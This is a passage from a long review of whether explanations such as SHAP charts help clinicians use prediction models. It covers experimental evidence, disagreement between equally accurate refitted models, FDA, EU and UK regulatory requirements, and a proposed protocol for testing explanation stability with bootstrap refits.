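| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Jabbour and colleagues estimate that the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but the interval is too wide to rule out a recovery of more than half of it. The evidence is clearer that clinicians who saw a biased prediction with an explanation did worse than they had with no AI.

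Inexperience may be part of the reason, since nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. The researchers also suggest that images may not describe a model's behavior well. The result may not apply to SHAP, because a bar chart of laboratory values gives a clinician more to check than an image does.

Wrong AI advice can still mislead physicians who have been trained to judge it. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour AI course that covered how to judge a model's answers, then assessed six written cases each. Physicians with access to accurate advice throughout averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, while those whose advice was wrong in three cases averaged 73.3%. In one of those three cases, the AI supported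 its diagnosis with a muscle test that was not in the information given to the physicians. Because every physician took the course, the trial cannot show how much the course helped.

Results for prescribing are similar. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, adding an explanation to the AI's suggestion did not significantly increase adherence compared with the suggestion alone. The paper also cites a study of psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect clinicians from intentionally poor recommendations.

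### Experiments on accuracy and reliance since 2025

Some studies find a benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller et al., 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 skin images, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. They first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis, and later with both the diagnosis and an explanation that highlighted a region and named the visual feature found there. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

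One changed answer moves a dermatologist's score by 6.25 points, so the average gain is a little under half a correct answer per dermatologist. Scores rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so practice or memory could account for some of the improvement. Chanda and colleagues think memory had little effect, because studies of radiology images suggest that physicians recognise few images they have seen before.

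In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found that explanations had no clear benefit on average. They asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The average error was 23.5 days without AI and 15.7 days with the model's predictions. With explanations as well, which matched parts of each image to parts of training images, it was 14.3 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had used its predictions unchanged.

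Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model's estimate:

$$\mathrm{WoA} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{revised estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{model's estimate}}$$

A sonographer who first estimates 20 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 24 and changes to 22 has moved halfway towards the model, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations. The researchers also counted how often clinicians relied on the model appropriately, meaning that they moved towards its estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and otherwise did not. This rose from 65.8% to 69.2%. Neither change was statistically significant, but a study with ten participants could easily miss a moderate effect.

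Individual results varied much more. With explanations, six clinicians became more accurate and four became less accurate. The largest improvement was 7.1 days and the largest deterioration was 4.6 days. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Chanda and colleagues also found no relationship between experience and benefit, but *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most.

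Explanations can also change how confident clinicians feel without making them more accurate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a system that shows a risk trajectory and a list of important features in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Clinicians reported less mental workload and more confidence, but their diagnostic accuracy was about the same. Greater confidence is useful only if clinicians are more confident when they are right. In a study reported by DHInsights, explanations written by a language model made physicians' confidence match their correctness more closely. Accuracy improved by 17.7% with these explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant.

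### Clinicians welcome explanations that match their expectations

An explanation can make a clinician more likely to accept a prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians decided on blood products for patients before surgery, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their decisions. They accepted the advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with only a SHAP chart. Among senior doctors, the weight of advice was 0.34 for the recommendation alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. The trial measured how much doctors accepted the advice, which benefits patients only if the advice is good.

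*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) found that domain experts based their trust on whether an explanation agreed with their prior knowledge, while laypeople tended to base theirs on whether it reflected the model faithfully. A kidney specialist who judged this way would trust either model A's explanation or model B's, since both inputs are plausible.

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular staff and showed them three explanations of one patient's risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. Twelve preferred the SHAP chart. Ten said it agreed with their own clinical reasoning, including a cardiologist who, like the chart, would have ranked NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, as the most important factor. But participants did not want to be told only what they already knew, and ten of the 15 found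 a simple two-factor rule too obvious or too narrow to be useful.

A study like this can show how clinicians read an explanation, what they misunderstand and what they say they would do with it. For example, six participants initially misread three separate what-if scenarios as a sequence over time, which is a good reason to redesign the display. The study cannot show how common these reactions are among cardiologists or whether explanations improve decisions, because Haas and colleagues recruited through professional networks, used a prototype with a single patient, and never tested whether participants would notice a wrong prediction.

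Clinicians' stated views on explanations can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that AI should explain its diagnosis. Yet half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation types tested. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that a persuasive explanation can create.

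Many clinicians may look at the explanation only if the prediction surprises them. One clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open it only if the predicted risk differed from their own impression. Such a clinician would not see that models A and B gave conflicting explanations for a patient who was obviously very ill.

### Two decisions

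If a hospital sends a nurse to check every patient whose predicted risk is above 50%, the patient with high creatinine and high urea gets a visit under either model A or model B, because the visit depends only on the predicted risk. The explanation may affect what the nurse looks at first, but both charts highlight a kidney test, and the nurse will examine the patient anyway.

This holds only if staff follow the rule. Suppose instead that a doctor will move the patient to intensive care if they judge the risk to be at least 50%, and their own initial estimate is 30%. If the doctor gives the model's 60% a weight of 0.57, the revised estimate is 47% and the patient stays on the ward. With a weight of 0.73, it is 52% and the patient moves. These weights come from the blood product trial and are only illustrative, but they show how a more convincing explanation could change a decision that depends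 only on the risk. If model A's chart matched the doctor's expectations and model B's did not, the choice of model could affect the decision even though nobody was treating creatinine or urea.

Explanation disagreement is more dangerous when clinicians use the explanation to choose a treatment. For example, two equally accurate models might both give a heart failure patient a 70% risk of decompensation, but the main driver is low haemoglobin in one explanation and high NT-proBNP in the other. Excess fluid can cause both, because it dilutes the blood and strains the heart. A doctor who treats the main driver might order a blood transfusion after seeing the first explanation and a diuretic, which removes fluid, after seeing the second. If excess fluid is the problem, the diuretic is likely to help, but the transfusion would add more fluid and could trigger the predicted decompensation.

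One of the cardiologists interviewed by Haas and colleagues recognised this danger, warning that a what-if scenario with higher haemoglobin "might prompt someone to give a transfusion", which would be the wrong step. Another participant said such scenarios showed which treatments to pursue. A third would use the SHAP chart to help set medication doses and would investigate problems such as anaemia. Investigating is much safer than treating the haemoglobin value directly, because further tests can show why it is low. But Mingels (2026), reanalysing interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, found that clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about how to act on a model's output.

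Differences between models' explanations change a patient's treatment only if the explanations show different main drivers and the clinician acts on the one shown. Suppose two models show different main drivers for 40% of patients, and clinicians act on the driver shown for 5% of those patients. The choice of model then changes treatment for 2% of all patients, or 20 in every 1,000. The studies above do not measure how often clinicians act on the driver shown.

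### What happens when clinicians see conflicting explanations?

There appears to be no published experiment in which clinicians saw conflicting explanations from equally accurate models. The closest clinical study is an interview study of disagreement between explanation methods. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses two patients whom an early-warning system had correctly flagged as likely to deteriorate, each with two explanations from different methods. For one patient, the first method's main factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the second method's factors did.

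The conflict did not greatly concern the participants as long as the predictions were accurate. Some pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same clinical decision. Twelve of the 14 saw explanations as a prompt to review the patient or as one consideration among many. Three thought ambiguous factors could cause confusion. One doctor preferred one method because it fitted what they already believed.

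This tolerance makes sense for an early-warning alert, where the first step is to see the patient regardless of the explanation. It is weak evidence about cases where clinicians use the explanation to choose a treatment. The participants also saw only correct predictions, so the study does not show whether conflicting explanations would help them catch an error.

*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) tested something closer to that, but outside medicine. People judged whether reviews were deceptive, with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them. When they also saw a second model's argument for the opposite answer, they agreed with fewer of the wrong predictions and trusted the predictions less, but their overall accuracy did not fall significantly. The models' predictions conflicted as well as their explanations, so people had an obvious reason to doubt the first model. Clinicians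 would not have that reason when models A and B both predict a risk of 60% but their explanations differ.

A trial could fill the gap by using two models whose accuracy differs by no more than a preset margin. The researchers would select real patient records for which the models predict nearly the same risk but their explanations list different main drivers, and check that the difference is not noise from the explanation method. For each patient, they would randomly assign each clinician to see the predicted risk alone, with the first model's explanation, with the second model's explanation, or with both. Clinicians would then decide separately how urgently to review the patient and which tests or treatments to order.

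The main comparison would be between the treatments chosen by clinicians who saw the first explanation and those chosen by clinicians who saw the second. The group that saw only the predicted risk would show whether either explanation was better than no explanation. The group that saw both would show whether revealing the conflict discourages clinicians from treating the factor an explanation names, or just leads them to pick the explanation they expected. Specialists with access to the full record, but not to the models, would judge which treatments were appropriate. Some cases should have a wrong predicted risk, to test whether either explanation helps clinicians notice the error.

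Such a trial would be feasible. If 15% of clinicians ordered a transfusion after seeing haemoglobin named as the main driver and 10% did so after seeing NT-proBNP, detecting the difference with 80% power would take roughly 680 decisions for each explanation. If 140 clinicians each judged 20 patients, each of the four groups would have 700 decisions. Jabbour and colleagues recruited more than three times as many participants.

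## What do regulators and reporting standards require today?

No rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to require a check on whether equally accurate models give different explanations for the same patient. The main reporting standards do not include one either. Regulators examine accuracy closely, and some also consider whether repeat measurements on one patient give similar results or whether clinicians can understand an explanation. Under one US exemption, a good explanation can help software avoid regulatory review.

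### The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices

FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives the most detailed US advice. It recommends what manufacturers should submit when applying to market a device that uses AI. It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Even the final version will not be binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the underlying laws. But they have good reason to follow the advice, because reviewers can ask for any further information they need to evaluate a product.

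The draft uses the definition of validation in FDA regulations, which is objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements for its intended use. The FDA asks manufacturers not to use "validation" to mean tuning a model during development. The consistency requirement applies to the finished device, not the procedure that produced it. Models A and B, which divide the credit between creatinine and urea in opposite ways, could both consistently meet the same requirements.

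The FDA recommends measuring performance on independent test data, generally from sites that did not supply the development data. Three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that manufacturers set the criteria for success before the study starts, report performance with confidence intervals, and analyse subgroups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race, disease severity, site and equipment. For a model that predicts a patient's future risk, the evidence may include discrimination and calibration. If a clinician makes the final decision, the FDA may also want to know how well the clinician performs with the device. For imaging aids, the main evidence is typically a study comparing clinicians' performance with and without the aid.

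Some of these tests could expose differences between A and B. Where the risk justifies it, the FDA wants manufacturers to test how a model performs when its inputs change in foreseeable ways. One such change would be a weaker correlation between creatinine and urea at another hospital, but the manufacturer would have to think of testing for it.

### Repeat measurements and equivalent models

The draft's advice on repeatability concerns variation in the measurements, not variation from retraining the model. The manufacturer measures the same patient several times, with the same operator and device or with different ones, and reports how much the output varies, for example as the standard deviation of the model's probability score. The FDA recommends such a study when feasible and appropriate, and accepts that some diagnostic devices do not need one.

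Models A and B could get identical results in this study. Suppose that repeat blood tests on one patient vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both creatinine and urea. The standard deviation of model A's log-odds is then

$$\sqrt{(1.0 \times 0.1)^2 + (0.2 \times 0.1)^2} \approx 0.10$$

Model B's is the same, because swapping the two coefficients does not change the sum. For the patient with c = u = 2, this is about 2.5 percentage points of risk. The explanations would also look stable, because creatinine's share under model A would vary by only about 0.1 around its value of 2.0. Replacing A with B, however, would change that share by 1.6.

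The FDA also recommends describing a model in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to "produce an equivalent model", which comes closer to the idea of a refit. The description should cover the model's inputs, architecture and parameters, how the developers selected its features, and how they trained it, including any regularisation.

A practitioner could copy the model exactly from its parameters, but following only the training procedure might produce model B instead of the manufacturer's model A. The draft does not define "equivalent", so it is unclear whether model B would count. It also does not list the random seed among the details, and the FDA does not recommend that anyone repeat the procedure and compare the resulting models. The description would still help a reviewer who wanted to try, but the reviewer would also need the training data.

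### Explanation tools in the FDA draft

The FDA discusses explanations in an appendix on transparency. It says explanation tools can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output. But it warns that the tools could "significantly mislead users" if manufacturers do not design them well and validate them for their intended users. The FDA therefore says manufacturers should test the tools appropriately, but the appendix does not specify how.

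The FDA recommends checking whether the intended users correctly understand, interpret and apply the information a device gives them. Doctors could pass such a test with either model's bar chart. Asking them what they would do next would be a more demanding test, and could reveal that some were treating the top-ranked input as a cause. Even this test would not show that another equally accurate model gives a different explanation.

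According to the appendix, telling users about a significant clinical risk, such as poor performance in some groups of patients, may not be enough to control it. The same probably applies to explanation disagreement. If doctors were choosing treatments based on the chart, a warning in the manual that a similar model might produce a different explanation would be weak protection.

The FDA recognises that models often rely on correlations that may not correspond to plausible biological mechanisms. It also warns about shortcuts, such as relying on a ruler in photographs to identify melanoma. Its main remedies are representative data, independent test sites and subgroup analysis, none of which involves comparing one refit of a model with another.

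### Retraining under a change control plan

Patients are most likely to encounter two versions of the same model when a manufacturer retrains it. Some changes to a device on the market require a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for specific changes in advance.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one. The guidance is final but not binding. However, the plans have a basis in statute,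 and a manufacturer can use this route only for changes that follow its authorised plan.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous version of the guidance, describes how such a plan should work for a retrained model. The manufacturer states what will trigger retraining, such as a set amount of new data or a shift in the patient population. The manufacturer also specifies which parts of the model may change, how test data will be kept separate from training data, and what results the retrained model must achieve. It then compares the retrained model with both the original device and the most recent version. If the retrained model misses a target and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the change.

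The 2024 guidance's main recommendations on retraining, performance evaluation and impact assessment do not cover explanations. It therefore seems that a manufacturer must check explanations for a permitted retraining only if its plan includes such a check.

Suppose a manufacturer retrains a hospital's model under an authorised plan, and the new version meets the targets because its AUC and calibration are unchanged. Before the update, a doctor sees a chart in which creatinine accounts for most of a patient's high predicted risk. After the update, urea accounts for most of it, although the patient's test results and predicted risk are the same. The FDA recommends telling users about differences in performance or inputs and about known problems that the update fixes. This update involves none of these, so the doctor might receive no warning.

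A manufacturer could catch the change within the existing framework, because it is supposed to check that the retrained model still meets every specification that retraining was not meant to affect. If one specification required the top-ranked input to stay the same for most test patients, model B would fail. The plan must also include an assessment of the risk of harm from each change, and a reviewer could ask whether that covers a reversed explanation. However, new data might give a better estimate of how creatinine and urea relate to the outcome, and the explanation should then change with the model.

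### Decision support that avoids FDA review

Some clinical prediction models do not need FDA approval. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's current interpretation of the Act, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is final guidance but, unlike the Act, is not binding. The agency issued it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction.

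Software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG waveform.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or individual test results.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

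The fourth criterion is the closest US law comes to requiring explanations, but it applies only to software whose maker wants to avoid device regulation. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, sets out what the FDA recommends. The software or its labelling should identify the inputs, describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and summarise the results of clinical studies. The output should give relevant information about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values. The FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to that patient.

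One example in the guidance is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its use is not urgent. It still fails the fourth criterion, partly because clinicians cannot see the "key variables that influenced the recommendations" and get too little information about its inputs and the data used to develop and validate it.

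A SHAP chart could supply the key variables, so Models A and B could both satisfy this part of the criterion even though the clinician would be reviewing a different basis for each. The criterion does not address what an equally accurate model would have shown.

The exemption excludes many hospital warning systems. The FDA thinks clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software that raises an alarm for sepsis is a device however good its explanations are. Before 2026 the FDA considered urgency under the third criterion, but it now does so only under the fourth. At the FDA's March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that predicting harm within 24 hours does not always rule out the exemption. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical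 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has still not clarified which decisions are "time critical".

A model that produces a single risk score is still legally a device, because the FDA treats a single specific output as failing the third criterion. However, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples of such software include a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains subject to regulation.

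Whether the FDA would regulate models A and B therefore depends on how hospitals used them. The manufacturer might not need FDA approval if clinicians used the predicted risk to plan follow-up over the next year, but the FDA would probably regulate the model if nurses used it to decide whom to check tonight. In the first case, the explanation would help the product avoid a review in which someone might have questioned that explanation. The FDA may ask for usability evidence when it is unclear whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, but it gives no specific advice on what that evidence should be.

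### European Union law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and is binding. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs assessment by an independent organisation (a notified body) before it can go on sale. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation and design the software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. A fixed model that always returns the same risk for the same inputs is repeatable in the ordinary sense, even if refitting it would give different results. The Regulation does not specifically require explanations of individual predictions.

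The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI-based medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, the features that help to explain the output. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to stay alert to the danger of relying on the output too much, and to disregard or override it when necessary.

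Either model's SHAP chart could help a manufacturer meet these requirements. The articles do not specify an explanation method or require explanations to stay the same across refits. Article 14 could still matter if staff misread the chart as a list of causes, because they would not be interpreting the output correctly.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a system's instructions to include, when appropriate, its performance for specific persons or groups. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* argues that developers could help to meet this requirement by reporting how much similarly accurate models differ in their predictions for a person. This is an interpretation, since Article 13 does not mention alternative models. Such reporting would also miss cases where models make the same prediction but explain it differently.

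Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk requirements would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. With either date, Articles 13 and 14 did not yet bind manufacturers of these devices in December 2026. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly.

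Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the AI system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage and eligibility for public healthcare services. Article 86 does not cover models that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, which probably excludes most of the clinical prediction models discussed so far.

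Article 86 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission's 2025 proposal would delay the high-risk rules it depends on, until December 2027 at the latest for Annex III uses. Where the right to an explanation applies, a patient could ask why a triage system had given them low priority, and the hospital would have to explain the decision it made with that system. The article does not require the hospital to say whether another equally accurate system would have led to a different decision or explanation.

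The AI Act also has a counterpart to the US change control plan. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes the provider specified in advance do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not trigger a new assessment. As in the United States, whether anyone checks the explanations would depend on what the provider put in its documentation.

### The United Kingdom and international principles

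In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are binding. Their software requirements, which derive from older EU law, cover repeatability, reliability and performance but do not mention refits or explanations of individual predictions. In 2022 the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published a programme of planned work on software and AI, including one project on interpretability and another on models that change after approval. Explanation disagreement would be relevant to both, but the programme does not place duties on manufacturers.

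The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in 2025. Neither version is binding. The seventh of the 2021 principles, which the FDA cites in its draft, recommends focusing on how well the clinician and the model perform together. Other principles recommend telling users the basis for a decision when it is available, and managing the risks of retraining, such as overfitting and bias. A developer could reasonably treat a reversed explanation as one of those risks, but the principles do not mention it.

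The table compares the main rules and guidance as they stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | Binding? | Performance | Stability | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | No | Independent test data, subgroups, confidence intervals | Repeat measurements on a patient, when feasible | Test explanation tools with intended users |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | No, but changes must follow the authorised plan | Compare the retrained model with the original and latest versions | No specific check beyond performance | No specific check in the 2024 recommendations |
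| US decision support exemption | Yes, the criteria are in statute | FDA recommends giving clinicians the validation results | No specific check | Clinicians must be able to review the basis |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Clinical evaluation | Repeatability of the device | No specific requirement |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Not yet for medical devices | Accuracy, including for specific persons or groups when appropriate | No comparison of refits | Users must be able to interpret the output |
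| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Only for uses in Annex III, with a delay proposed | Not covered | Not covered | Right to an explanation of the decision |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations | Yes | Performance in line with the intended use | Repeatability of the device | No specific requirement |
| International good-practice principles | No | Clinician and model tested together | Manage the risks of retraining | Give the basis for a decision when available |

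### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Separate standards apply to published studies of clinical prediction models. TRIPOD+AI, published in the *BMJ* in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what to report when developing or evaluating a model. PROBAST+AI, published in the same journal in 2025, helps readers judge these studies with 16 questions about the quality of a model's development and 18 about the risk of bias in its evaluation.

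Neither TRIPOD+AI nor PROBAST+AI is law. Journals can require authors to complete TRIPOD+AI, and researchers reviewing the evidence on a group of models can use PROBAST+AI to decide which studies to trust. The FDA cites the original PROBAST in its draft when it discusses keeping test data separate from development data.

| Subject | TRIPOD+AI: what to report | PROBAST+AI: what to judge |
|---|---|---|
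| Performance | The measures used (item 12e) and the results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups (item 23a) | Whether the researchers evaluated performance appropriately, including calibration and discrimination |
| Model building | The type of model, every building step, any tuning and the method of internal validation (item 12c) | Whether the methods were sound, including the handling of overfitting |
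| Differences between hospitals or countries | How the researchers handled variation in the model's parameters and performance (item 12d), and any results on performance (item 23b) | Whether the data and analysis suit the intended use |
| Access to the model | Enough detail for others to make predictions and evaluate the model (item 22), and whether the code is available (item 18f) | Not its main purpose |
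| Different predictions from refits | No dedicated item | No dedicated question |
| Different explanations from refits | No dedicated item | No dedicated question |

Item 12d comes closest to the kidney example. If researchers fitted a model separately in two hospitals and got something like A in one and B in the other, the item would prompt them to describe how they handled the difference in coefficients. Two refits on resampled data from one hospital could differ just as much, but the item would not apply to them because it concerns variation between places.

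Full access to the model helps other researchers test it, but doesn't show them the equally accurate alternatives. To find those, they would need the data and code to refit the model, and under item 18 authors only have to state whether these are available, not share them.

PROBAST+AI would probably give the same rating to a study of model A and an otherwise identical study of model B. This is reasonable because the tool is meant to judge whether performance estimates are trustworthy, and both models' estimates would be. But a low risk-of-bias rating should not reassure a clinician about a model's explanation.

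Many developers already produce the models needed for a comparison. Item 12c of TRIPOD+AI covers internal validation, which often involves bootstrapping and can produce several hundred refitted models. Developers usually publish a single corrected estimate of performance. TRIPOD+AI does not call for reporting each refitted model's predictions for individual patients or the inputs it relied on.

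## How could a validation study test for explanation disagreement?

There appears to be no standard method for comparing the explanations of refitted models, but researchers have tried most of the parts separately. Put together, they suggest the following protocol:

1. State what clinicians will use the explanation for.
2. Fix the performance tolerance in advance.
3. Repeat the whole development procedure many times.
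4. Keep the refits that meet the tolerance.
5. Explain the same patients, with the same settings, for every refit.
6. Measure explainer noise separately.
7. Report disagreement for each patient and each subgroup.
8. Examine the patients whose explanations split.

The developer would usually have to run this protocol, because refitting requires the development data. A hospital with only the finished model can still test that model directly.

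### Decisions to make before refitting

The purpose of the explanation determines which differences matter. If doctors will investigate the top-ranked factor, the study should count how often the models rank different factors first. If doctors will read the top three bars of a chart, it is more useful to measure how many of those factors the models share and whether they agree on the direction of each shared factor's effect. Inputs that would prompt the same action can count as one. Creatinine and urea would both lead a doctor to check the kidneys, so a study might group them, and models A and B would then agree. The developer should fix the groups in advance, since enough grouping would make almost any disagreement disappear.

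Published studies set the tolerance in very different ways. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) keeps every forecasting model within 5% of the best validation score, while *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) allows 15%. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead keeps the 25 models with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, even if the last is much worse than the first. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures the tolerance from a reference model that performs satisfactorily, and leaves its size to be chosen for each application.

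The natural reference for a clinical model is the model the hospital will use. The tolerance should cover calibration as well as AUC, and the developer should score every refit on the same patients, all of them excluded from development. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original patients, some of them more than once, so refits tend to perform slightly worse than the deployed model. Most refits could fail a very strict tolerance, so the study should report how many did.

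### Refitting the model and explaining the patients

Each bootstrap refit should repeat every step of model development, as Riley and Collins recommend, including tuning and predictor selection. Anything that would change if the developer started again should also change between refits. For neural networks, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* includes a baseline in which the starting weights, the order of the training examples and dropout all change at once, as they ordinarily do.

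The developer's choice of settings also affects the explanations. Bensmail simulated 350 researchers who each averaged explanations over a range of penalty strengths. The centre of the range largely determined which fitted model the average most resembled, with a rank correlation of 0.92. A developer should therefore list all the settings it would have accepted and refit the model using settings drawn from the whole list.

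*MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* shows how much a clinical model can change when it is refitted. The researchers used three features of MRI scans to predict how 49 patients with a growth hormone disorder would respond to drugs, and then repeated the model's development in 1,000 bootstrap samples. On average, 26% of the refits classified a patient differently from the published model, and most refits did so for six patients. One of the three original features was selected again in 50.5% of the refits, and the other two in 27.0% and 15.5%. The paper calls the first feature consistently robust, which overstates its stability because about half the refits dropped it. These figures include every refit, not only the equally accurate ones.

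The developer should explain every refit on the same patients, with the same explanation method and the same background patients. Each refit has its own bootstrap sample, so if the software draws the background patients from that sample, they will change along with the model.

To measure explainer noise, the developer can explain one refit several times with new random samples, as Hwang and colleagues did. In their credit default data, explanations from several types of model sometimes varied more when the predicted risk was below 10% or above 90% than when it was near 50%. A validation study that checked only borderline patients would therefore miss any unstable explanations of confident predictions.

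### An invented patient

Suppose a model predicts death in hospital from lactate, creatinine, age and other inputs. High lactate often means that the tissues are short of oxygen. The developer has 200 refits that meet the tolerance. For one patient, the refits predict risks ranging from 11% to 27%. Lactate contributes most to the prediction in 122 refits (61%), creatinine in 60 (30%) and age in 18 (9%).

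If the hospital reviews every patient whose risk is above 10%, it will review this patient whichever refit it uses. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* gives a real example of this. For a child with a predicted risk of 20%, 95% of the refits gave a risk between 10% and 30%, so those refits all put the child above the study's threshold of 8%.

The explanations are less consistent. The chance that two randomly chosen refits both put lactate first is 0.61 × 0.61, and the same calculation applies to the other factors:

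$$0.61^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.09^2 \approx 0.47$$

Two refits therefore name the same leading factor only about 47% of the time.

A hospital that uses one particular model would want a different figure, the share of refits that agree with that model. This share is 61% if the hospital's model puts lactate first, but only 9% if it puts age first. The deployed model can easily be in the minority, as the published acromegaly model was for six patients. These percentages are estimates. With 200 refits, the 61% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and with 1,000 refits it would be about 3.

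The developer next has to check whether something other than the model explains the disagreement. If running the explainer twice on the same refit gives the same leading factor 95% of the time, explainer noise accounts for little of it, but differences in predicted risk might account for more. Suppose 80 of the refits predict a risk between 17% and 20%, and the leading factor is lactate in 49 of them, creatinine in 25 and age in 6. Two refits picked at random from these 80 have the same leading factor slightly less than half the time, so the explanations disagree even when the predictions are close.

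The sizes of the shares matter as well. If lactate is a very close second in 40 of the 60 refits that put creatinine first, their charts would show two bars of similar length, and a doctor would probably consider both. The other 20 refits, in which creatinine is well ahead, would be more worrying, because a doctor might look for a kidney problem and pay less attention to the lactate.

An average over all patients could hide cases like this one. Riley and colleagues note that risk estimates are more uncertain for people with unusual combinations of characteristics, and the same may be true of explanations. Miller and Blume suggest a checklist for prediction instability that includes checking whether the instability is worse in particular subgroups and whether those patients are near a treatment threshold. A study of explanations could include the same checks.

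Clinicians should then read the records of the patients whose explanations disagree most. They might find a data error, or a factor that nobody would act on. Because the explanations for the invented patient disagree over lactate and creatinine, the study could next test how well the model predicts when only one of them is high.

### What refits cannot show

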